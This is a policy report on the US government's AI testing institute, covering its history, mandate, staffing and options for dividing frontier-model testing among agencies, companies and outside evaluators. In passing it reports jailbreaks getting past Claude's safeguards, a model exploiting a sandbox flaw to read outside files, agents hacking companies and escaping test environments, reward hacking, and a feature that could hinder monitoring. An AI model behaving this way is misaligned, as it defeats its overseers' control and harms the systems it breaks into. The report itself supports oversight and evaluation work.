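# Strengthening the US AI Safety Institute and building government capacity to test frontier AI models

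## The US testing institute: origins, changes of name and present condition

The United States government has one civilian office whose main job is testing the most capable AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that maintains the country's measurement standards and publishes widely used cybersecurity guidance. The department announced the office in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by 30 September 2026 was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Bills, contracts and press reports use whichever name was current, so this report calls it the US institute and uses the three names only for dated events. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also had "Safety"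 in its name until 2025.

The US institute cannot license a model, fine a developer or block a release. Companies hand over their models because they choose to.

### What a government test is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that counted as frontier in 2024 would not count now. An evaluation, or test, is a structured attempt to find out what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers set a task, decide in advance what counts as success, run the model and compare its score with those of other models or human experts. To measure hacking ability, for instance, they can give a model a program with a known flaw and record whether it finds the flaw and writes working code to exploit it.

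Scoring is harder when the model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task of many steps on its own. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, gave the example of booking a flight. Older methods checked only whether the agent ended up with the right booking. A tester who does not read the intermediate steps can miss a serious mistake in them.

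What a score means also depends on elicitation and safeguards. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best through prompts, tools, time and computing budget. If testers make only a half-hearted attempt, a dangerous model can look harmless. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. When a model refuses, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards, so developers often supply a reduced-safeguard model, a version with the safeguards weakened or removed.

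In autumn 2024, the US institute and UK AISI carried out a pre-deployment evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, testing it before its public release. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development. The American testers also tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round safeguards, and in most cases these got past the safeguards they tested. A developer that learns of such weaknesses before release can still add filters or delay the release.

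The timing of a test matters most for open-weight models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. Once a developer has posted them publicly, nobody can recall them. The US institute tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026, according to NIST's list of updates. The test could inform American officials and users about the model but gave them no say over its release.

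Government does not have to do all of this work itself. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research, test models they did not build. Agencies can also use federally funded research and development centers, such as MITRE or Lincoln Laboratory. These are nonprofits that work for a sponsoring agency and face restrictions on working for others.

### Founding, and the loss of the founding order

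The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. The department set up the institute to carry out the AI testing and guidance work that the order assigned to NIST. Congress passed no law creating it. The institute made its first agreements with developers in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release.

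In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, which had explained why the institute existed. A later order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), refers to this as ending "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". The institute stayed open because the Commerce Department had created it administratively and could keep it going the same way. This was weak protection, because a secretary can also redirect or close an office set up without Congress, and for some months nobody outside the department knew which would happen. The administration left the institute out of an AI summit in Paris that winter.

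By late May, a draft press release had given the institute a new name but left its responsibilities, including international work, largely the same, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change a few days later, the name had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, without the word "safety." ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Lutnick had already explained the idea at an awards ceremony on 27 May. He said that companies and customers want somewhere to ask whether a model is safe, and that "we're not going to regulate it."

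### The mandate of June 2025

The renamed center became industry's primary contact in the federal government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. Its duties, which NIST lists in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, have barely changed since, apart from their wording. It is to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also writes guidelines on securing AI systems, helps industry draft voluntary standards, and develops test methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.

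The rest of the mandate is international. The institute assesses the capabilities of American and adversary systems, how widely people are adopting foreign ones, and the state of international competition. It searches adversaries' models for security holes and for backdoors, meaning hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. It also represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That last duty fits poorly with the others, because a testing body needs foreign counterparts to trust its measurements, and this one must also dispute their rules.

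People disagreed about how much had changed. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written by MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the new center as a continuation of the institute's core mission. That seems right for the testing of frontier models for dangerous capabilities, since both the agreements and the work survived. The scope did narrow, however, probably mostly because of the word "demonstrable." It favors harms that a tester can show in a laboratory today over those that rest on an argument about future systems, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The distinction has since become less clear, because testers can now observe agents acting outside their instructions.

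### Seventeen tasks

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then gave the institute seventeen tasks. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes them as covering measurement science, coordination between agencies, voluntary standards, security research, national-security evaluations, and analysis of global competition. The tasks include working with developers to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, and studying whether Chinese models conform to Communist Party talking points. NIST considers all seventeen still in force, though only Congress can appropriate money for them.

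The plan directed NIST and the institute to work with AI and security specialists on handling AI incidents, which include attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction. NIST held a workshop in May 2026 that drew more than 400 participants, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. In October, fifteen months after the plan, the institute, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for developers on agents that act without instruction and undermine the limits their operators have set during training or testing. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the recommended steps include shutting down the behavior, confirming containment before the agents resume work, and notifying the government.

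The institute also signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI models when federal agencies buy them.

### 2026: more agreements, less control

The institute's formal reach grew on 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also said that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some on advanced models that remained unreleased. The count includes tests made both before and after release, so it does not show how many came before. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which goes beyond the unclassified evaluations that the institute is mandated to lead. Evaluators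 from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of federal agencies that the institute convenes to share expertise on AI and national security.

White House officials soon told the institute to take the announcement down while they finished a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Trump signed that order, number 14409, on 2 June. It introduced the category of "covered frontier model", a model whose cyber capability passes a classified threshold. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of the work in its section on frontier models. Some administration officials thought this assigned a new group to do the institute's existing work, according to the Hindustan Times.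 A national-security memorandum from the same week named security officials, but not the institute, in its section on AI threats.

In Congress, by contrast, the House science committee advanced a bill on 25 June from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put the institute into law and authorize its funding, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorization permits a program and its spending but doesn't provide the money, so even if the bill passed, the institute's budget would depend on a separate appropriations law.

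In the meantime, the institute's evaluations appear to have had little influence on the Commerce Department's decision to impose export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the institute seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that its director had briefings on the technical capabilities. Transformer attributes the decision to a contest among the president's advisers and several business leaders. This is a journalist's reconstruction and the participants may remember it differently, but it is consistent with the order of 2 June.

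The third name came from a government-wide change in vocabulary. On 29 September Trump ordered executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their public communications, websites and reports. NIST was using the name CAISSI the next day. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* notes that the new term covers exactly the technologies in the existing legal definition of AI, and that agencies need not revise older contracts or regulations. The new name does not reflect a change in what the institute tests. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean systems far beyond human ability, but the institute still examines the same commercial models as before.

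### The institute in December 2026

NIST describes the institute as a research unit that reports directly to the NIST director. (The Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department, which suggests more separation from NIST than it has.) It has offices in Washington and in downtown San Francisco, close to several of the companies whose models it tests. Staff work in person and must be US citizens. NIST lists six teams:

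| Team | Work |
|---|---|
| Agent Security | Attacks on AI agents, including hijacking, poisoned training data and jailbreaks; reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended; guidance on secure deployment |
| Applied Systems | Performance in real use, through field tests and productivity studies; checks on whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to |
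| Chem/Bio | Chemical and biological capabilities, including the prediction and design of biological molecules, and their effect on national security |
| Cyber | Offensive hacking: finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits and automating attacks |
| Frontier Assessment | General capabilities of US and foreign models; pre-deployment evaluations with developers; briefings for officials; infrastructure for large tests at short notice |
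| Partnerships | Agreements with developers and universities; guidelines for industry and agencies; voluntary standards |

The division into teams follows the mandate closely. Cyber and Chem/Bio cover the named "demonstrable risks", and Frontier Assessment does most of the work on foreign AI. No team has loss of control as its stated subject, and none is listed as testing whether a model deceives its operators or resists shutdown. Agent Security comes nearest with its work on reward hacking, and the October practices show that the institute does deal with the problem.

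Arvind Raman, formerly dean of engineering at Purdue University, has been the institute's acting head since July 2026, when Chris Fall resigned after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman is also the director of NIST, the post to which the institute's head reports. In practice, the institute may report to the White House instead. On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior institute officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, in which officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. NIST last updated its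 description of the institute on 30 September, before either account appeared.

Critics of the new arrangement told the Associated Press that it could let politics alter or mute the findings, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could turn out to be true. The institute's results played only a small part in the Mythos and Fable decision, so it has something to gain from access to the president, but its results will be less useful to everyone else if they suspect that the White House has edited them.

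The institute's budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of UK AISI's, according to Associated Press figures. It has no permanent director, and NIST says that none of its six teams is hiring. Transformer notes that no one in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to act on its findings. In June, administration officials told it to stop issuing its model assessments, and it has been unclear since then how much of its work the public will see.

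The Associated Press slightly overstates the change in reporting that the institute has stopped publishing its research. The institute still issues guidance, and on 24 November it opened a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model. NIST's page for the institute also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, after the reported halt.

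There was no announcement about the institute in the first days of December. On 3 December administration officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) mentions no role for the institute in the meeting or the agreement. Some proposals in Congress would require continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, but WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* found no consensus yet on which ideas could reach a final bill.

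## Dividing the testing between government, companies and outside evaluators

Developers run most tests of frontier models themselves. They usually publish the results in a system card, a long document released with a new model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's staff ran most of the evaluations. Anthropic also drew the conclusions, judging with some uncertainty that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

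Outside evaluators did a smaller share of the testing. METR tested whether the model could speed up AI research, and its findings were consistent with the company's assessment that the risk was low. Another testing partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

Governments also test models, through the US institute, UK AISI and some agencies with special knowledge of a field. Of these agencies, the main example is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons, which examines models in its own field.

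| | Developer | Outside evaluator | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Complete, including training records and versions without safeguards | Whatever the developer allows, sometimes only briefly | Whatever the developer allows under a voluntary agreement |
| Independence | None from the company's commercial interest | Partial, because the developer picks the evaluator and can end the work | No commercial stake, but exposed to politics |
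| Expertise | Strongest on the model itself | Strong on particular questions, such as loss of control | Strongest on weapons and foreign threats; few AI engineers in the US institute |
| Classified knowledge | Little | Little | Extensive, but spread over several agencies |
| Comparing rivals | Mostly from published scores | Possible where several companies admit the same evaluator | Possible for unreleased models from every company with an agreement |

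### Secret knowledge and the nuclear case

The usual argument for government testing is that some tests need information the government keeps secret, which is true, and companies make this argument too. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the national-security expertise needed for such tests as "uniquely held" by the American and British institutes and the agencies they work with. Microsoft was announcing agreements with both institutes, so it had reason to be polite, but it was also admitting that it could not do these tests alone.

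Nuclear weapons are the clearest case because the law treats information about them differently. Information is normally classified only when officials decide to classify it, but under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a student working from library books. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson apply this rule to AI models. They draw on a 1979 case in which a court stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article by Howard Morland, who had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from interviews and public material. The individual facts were available to anyone, but the government argued that the danger lay in combining them, which language models do well. Zhang and Henderson conclude that a model's output could break the law in the same way, though they are reasoning by analogy from a ruling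 that does not bind other courts.

If a company's own testers get a model to produce a bomb design, they can't check whether the design would work, because the information they would need is classified. They may also have created classified material on an office computer.

Anthropic brought in the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in April 2024. The agency spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment, using hostile prompts to see what they would reveal. It then wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list's classification low enough to share with Anthropic. The company used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations automatically.

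Checking the classifier was harder, since the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic would not share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly, and Anthropic refined it and tried again.

In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. If every error was a missed weapons prompt, then weapons prompts made up about 73 percent of the test set (3.8 divided by 5.2), which leaves roughly 80 harmless ones. Zero errors in 80 attempts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to nearly 4 percent. Harmless conversations are far more common in real use than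 in the test, so even a low rate would produce many false alarms. After Anthropic deployed the classifier, it produced some false alarms when events in the Middle East led users to discuss nuclear weapons. A second step, which reviewed flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as talk about the news.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, regards the exercise as security theater. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, there is nothing for the classifier to protect. The Morland case weakens this objection, since he never saw any secrets either. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, raises a more serious doubt. Its *Research Update* (2026), which deals with the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of civilian plants, says that an attacker's main obstacle is obtaining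 the material, and that knowledge matters less. The Forum suggests that testing the defenses of nuclear sites may be more useful than testing models. But it agrees that companies struggle to design good tests or set meaningful thresholds without realistic information about threats, much of which is classified.

The nuclear case shows that some tests need the government, but not that tests in every other subject do. Nuclear weapons information is classified as soon as it is created. No similar rule covers biology or computer security, and a company can hire excellent virologists and hackers.

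### No commercial stake, but a political one

A developer that finds a dangerous capability in its own model may have to delay a product, and an outside evaluator that reports one may lose a client. Government testers don't have these commercial interests, so their findings ought to be easier to believe.

Government testers do work for politicians, however. By March 2026 President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Energy Department was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). In August a federal judge called the government's actions "illegal and baseless" (FedScoop, 2026, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*). A month later Anthropic lost its fight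 against one of those actions, the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The dispute therefore put the best example of government and company testers working together at risk for reasons unrelated to nuclear safety.

Government testers' independence from AI companies is valuable only if the testers are also protected from pressure by their own superiors. Without that protection, a finding against one company may look like a favor to its rivals.

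### A view across companies

A developer knows its own unreleased model thoroughly but knows very little about its competitors'. In its September system card, Anthropic generally took the figures for other companies' models from those companies' published results or from public leaderboards. Those tests can use different prompts, tools and amounts of computing power, so a gap between two scores may reflect how the models were tested more than the models themselves.

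A government with agreements across the industry can give every model the same test under the same conditions before release. It can then tell whether a worrying result is specific to one company or common to the whole field, which officials need to know when deciding how to respond. METR and similar groups could do some of this, but each company decides separately whether to give them access. This is probably the most widely applicable argument for government testing, because it holds for every subject tested and does not depend on secret information.

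### The case against

The first complaint about government testing is that it duplicates companies' work. A government office that reruns a public benchmark will usually get the same number as a company that ran it competently, so it has good reason to be selective. It should still check some results, because companies make mistakes and have an interest in how their models score.

Government testers may also be less skilled than the people who built the model. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* similarly notes that AI companies have technical knowledge that regulators may lack, and that detailed rules could soon become obsolete. The worry is fair for the US institute, which has a small budget, but the problem seems to be resources more than government itself. UK AISI is far better funded, and in July 2026 Anthropic reported UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 5 on simulated computer networks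 alongside its own results. The NNSA also did not need to match the skill of Anthropic's engineers, because it supplied the nuclear knowledge and the company built the classifier.

People can also mistake a government test for an endorsement. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, warns that customers can read a favorable report with a narrow scope as approval of the whole system (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). She is writing about private auditors, but the mistake is even easier to make with a report from a federal agency. A company could truthfully advertise that the government had tested its model, even if the test covered only hacking. Testers can reduce this risk by stating what they left out and never declaring that a model passed, though they can't control how companies advertise the results.

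The best-supported objection is that voluntary testing may turn into licensing. The executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to covered frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. It expressly rules out mandatory licensing, but an early, unsigned draft would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order also lets officials help choose the trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that this could let an administration use the process against companies it is in conflict with. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, a law-firm analysis, suggests that participation may be almost mandatory in practice, because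 a company that declines risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

The same month, the administration forced Anthropic to disable its newest models, citing what the company called unspecified national-security concerns, PBS reported. In November, two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced a bill that would in effect create a licensing system by requiring developers to submit covered models to the NSA. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing a model. MeriTalk notes that a developer could still go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

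The drift is real, but testing does not seem to be causing it. The US institute's evaluations apparently had little influence on the government's decisions about Anthropic's models in June. Officials worried about a model can restrict it with or without a good test, but a good test at least gives them and the company specific results to argue about. Whether reviews should be compulsory is a separate choice for Congress.

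### The White House accord

In September the administration moved the other way. On the 29th Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed cases in which models got out of test environments or into other people's systems, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* recounts. The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

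1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems unexpectedly.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

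Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it has no legal force or penalties, and no agency supervises it. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later. The accord was still a change for the administration, whose officials had distrusted the best-qualified outside evaluators because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favor slowing AI development (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*).

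At the meeting on 3 December, the companies accepted the end-of-December deadline for the internal team and the external auditor. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. They will aim to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. The order is odd because the auditors could arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to audit against.

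Desai's main criticism is that nobody has defined who may audit, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a demanding evaluator and another could hire the firm that designed its controls, and both would have kept their commitments. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, published methods and independent review of the auditors' work. Her firm sells AI audits and would probably profit from such rules, but anyone can see the gap she describes.

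The accord also made the government's role less clear. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts June's plan for officials to examine models before release with the autumn's endorsement of "self-policing." Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies set up their own evaluations and also hire outsiders. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the same reporter that leaving this unclear weakens independent checks on systems that can do real harm.

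Koepke's question has an answer, though the administration has not given it. The accord's external auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended, not how dangerous its model is. An auditor without security clearances can't compare the model's abilities with what the government knows about real weapons or attackers, and an auditor working for one company won't normally see its rivals' unreleased models. Someone also has to decide who is fit to audit, and some draft laws would have the government license independent auditors. The accord does not provide for any of this work.

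### How freely staff can talk to outsiders

An outside evaluator relies on the company's staff to explain what the records mean and where to look. The most important recent example came after OpenAI's agents hacked several companies in the summer of 2026, most seriously the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records. Their report revealed the scale of the attack, although they called their investigation "brief," according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

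In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. It has not published details of the alleged violations. In a statement published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied firing anyone for raising concerns and said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors, whom it intended to embed in the company.

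The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, without details or anything in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* reproduces. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang said her case concerned an executive's email, which she could still open because IT had never removed access she once needed for work. In their joint letter, which Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* summarizes, they wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

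According to later reporting, OpenAI was investigating who had disclosed a feature of its Astra model that could make the model harder to monitor. Security officers reportedly found disappearing messages turned on in some of the researchers' Signal chats (The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*). The three researchers deny being the source. Korbak said the company accused him of using "unsanctioned channels" to reach a third party.

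Outsiders can't settle who is right, and a company is entitled to protect unreleased designs. But the dispute damages outside evaluation either way. On both accounts, contact with an outside evaluator was part of what went wrong, and OpenAI has not said publicly what contact was allowed. A cautious employee will conclude that it is safer to say little. Wang said she feared staff would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really happening. OpenAI has promised to embed assessors in the company, but that won't help much if staff avoid them.

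Companies could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation starts, what staff may tell the evaluator and through which channels. Government testers need the same assurance because they also depend on the staff of the company they are examining.

### Three ways to divide the work

The government could repeat the companies' tests, which is the most convincing check on a wrong or flattering result but takes by far the most work. Anthropic's September system card covers seven areas and runs to more than 200 pages. An office of the US institute's size could not repeat all that testing for one model within the 30 days the June order allows, let alone for models from five or six developers.

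The government could instead audit the companies' tests by reading the plans and logs, checking a sample of the raw results and asking whether the testers tried to get the model's best performance. An audit costs less and can catch careless work or selective reporting, but it can't reveal a danger the company never thought to look for. It also depends heavily on staff being candid.

The government could instead run only the tests that others cannot, namely those that require classified knowledge and those that compare rival companies' models. This makes the most of a small budget. But officials may end up taking the companies' word for everything else, and government testers who never run ordinary evaluations may lose the skill to run the specialized ones.

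The last option looks best as the core of the US institute's work, along with some auditing and a few repeated tests that the companies can't predict. A developer that doesn't know which result the government will check has a reason to be careful with all of them. With much more money, the institute could shift more of its work to repeating tests, at least those that release decisions depend on.

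The company should run most of a bioweapons test, including automated laboratory-design tasks and studies of whether the model helps people. Anthropic already does both. An outside evaluator should check the grading and try to get past the safeguards with its own prompts. Government specialists with clearances should advise on which steps stop people from making a weapon, and grade any answers that are too sensitive for company staff. They could then give the company warning signs that it is allowed to see, as the NNSA did. The company should not decide alone that a model falls just short of a dangerous threshold when its own experts are unsure.

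In a cyber test, the government needs to do more of the work itself. Companies can run the public benchmarks, which for Mythos 5.1 included finding flaws in open-source software and exploiting the Firefox browser. But under the June order, the NSA director makes the final decision on which models count as covered, using a classified benchmark that no private body can run. The government should also test every company's model on the same simulated networks so that the scores are comparable. Outside evaluators are better placed to investigate what a model did after it escaped, as METR and Redwood did, provided the company lets them stay long enough.

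Tests of general capabilities such as coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning don't require secret information, so companies and outside evaluators can run nearly all of them. METR's work on whether models can speed up AI research is one example. The government should keep a short common set of tasks and run it on every frontier model it can get, including foreign open-weight ones. It should look more closely only when a score jumps or doesn't match the developer's published results.

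## Choosing the agency and giving it a legal footing

The two jobs that government does best call for different kinds of agency. Tests that depend on secret knowledge need people with security clearances, most of whom work in defense, energy or intelligence. Comparing every company's models needs an office that rival developers will trust with unreleased products, and the comparison is worth more if outsiders can read it. No existing agency is well equipped for both. The main candidates compare roughly as follows:

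| Home | Technical skill | Clearances | Openness | Trust from industry | Freedom from political direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, the present home | Strong in measurement; small AI staff | Some, with help from other agencies | High by habit, but officials halted its model reports in June | Highest | Weak |
| Separate Commerce office | The same, if the staff move with it | As at NIST | Depends on the rules Congress writes | Good, but lower if it also licenses auditors | Weaker still, being closer to the secretary |
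| NSA | Probably the best in hacking; much less in biology | Complete | Very low | Mixed | Weak |
| Energy Department and its laboratories | Best in nuclear matters; strong in other sciences and computing | Extensive | Moderate | Good | Moderate |
| New agency | None at first | None at first | Whatever Congress requires | Unknown | Strongest on paper |

### Five possible homes

The case for NIST rests on its reputation and its existing staff. Transformer reported in July that the institute is generally thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, so a developer can show it an unreleased model without giving evidence to its regulator. That probably helps explain why OpenAI urged officials in June to preserve the institute's power, when security officials were gaining influence. NIST's weakness is its low rank within the government.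 The institute's head answers to the NIST director, who answers to the commerce secretary, and most of the people who settled the June dispute over Anthropic's models were in other parts of the government or outside it.

A separate office within Commerce would remove one of those layers, but some lawmakers would still see a conflict, because the department's mission of promoting economic growth can clash with a warning about a valuable product. The office would also lose NIST's procedures for reviewing publications and have none unless Congress wrote new ones.

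The NSA has hackers and staff with security clearances. But analysts cited by the Hindustan Times say security agencies are unlikely to share findings as the institute did, and companies may change their release plans if they expect security officials to slow them down. The NSA also has its own interest in the results, because it exploits software flaws to gather intelligence as well as helping to fix them, and could use a model that finds such flaws. It is also part of the Defense Department, which has spent much of 2026 in a legal fight with one of the main developers.

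The Department of Energy is the best alternative to NIST. Its laboratories have expertise in weapons science, secure buildings and some of the world's largest computers, and the department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Contractors manage most of the laboratories, which partly insulates researchers from political appointees. Transformer reported that some members of the House science committee have considered moving the institute to the Energy, State or Defense Department. But Energy is still subject to political pressure, and it reviewed its Anthropic contracts when the president turned against the company. Commercial AI would also have to compete with nuclear weapons for the department's attention.

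Congress could give a new agency a director with a fixed term and a duty to publish. Protecting that director from removal would be difficult, because in 2020 and 2021 the Supreme Court struck down limits on the president's power to remove the single heads of two agencies. The agency would also start without staff, clearances or agreements with developers. Its supporters mostly want it to do more than test models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a proposal from Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed for an independent AI safety agency, alongside a ban on superintelligence.

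For testing alone, NIST looks like the best home for the institute for the next few years. NIST can borrow cleared experts from other agencies more easily than the NSA can become more open, and moving the institute would delay its work and probably cause some staff to leave.

### How the TRAINS Taskforce joins the agencies

The institute already borrows experts through the TRAINS Taskforce, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security, which it founded in November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

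- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Pentagon's digital and AI office
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

Members contribute specialists and equipment, develop tests together, and run joint red-teaming exercises on nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part.

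The institute obtains the model from the developer, opens the test to the other members and passes the findings to the national-security agencies that need them. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) calls the institute the "central hub" for this work. Developers don't have to negotiate with half a dozen agencies, and an NIH biologist and an NSA hacker can examine the same model.

The weakness of TRAINS is that its chair can invite agencies but can't give them orders. Executive Order 14409 showed this by putting the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of a classified cyber benchmark and giving NIST only a consulting role. The NSA and CISA both belong to TRAINS, but NIST's March presentation doesn't list the Treasury as a member. The government therefore has two groups of agencies examining the hacking abilities of the same models. CISA is also in poor shape. The Brennan Center notes that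 the administration has cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

The institute still has some role despite the order. Transformer reported in July that the institute would have a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards the White House was preparing, and CNA reported in October that it had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment.

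### Direction from the White House

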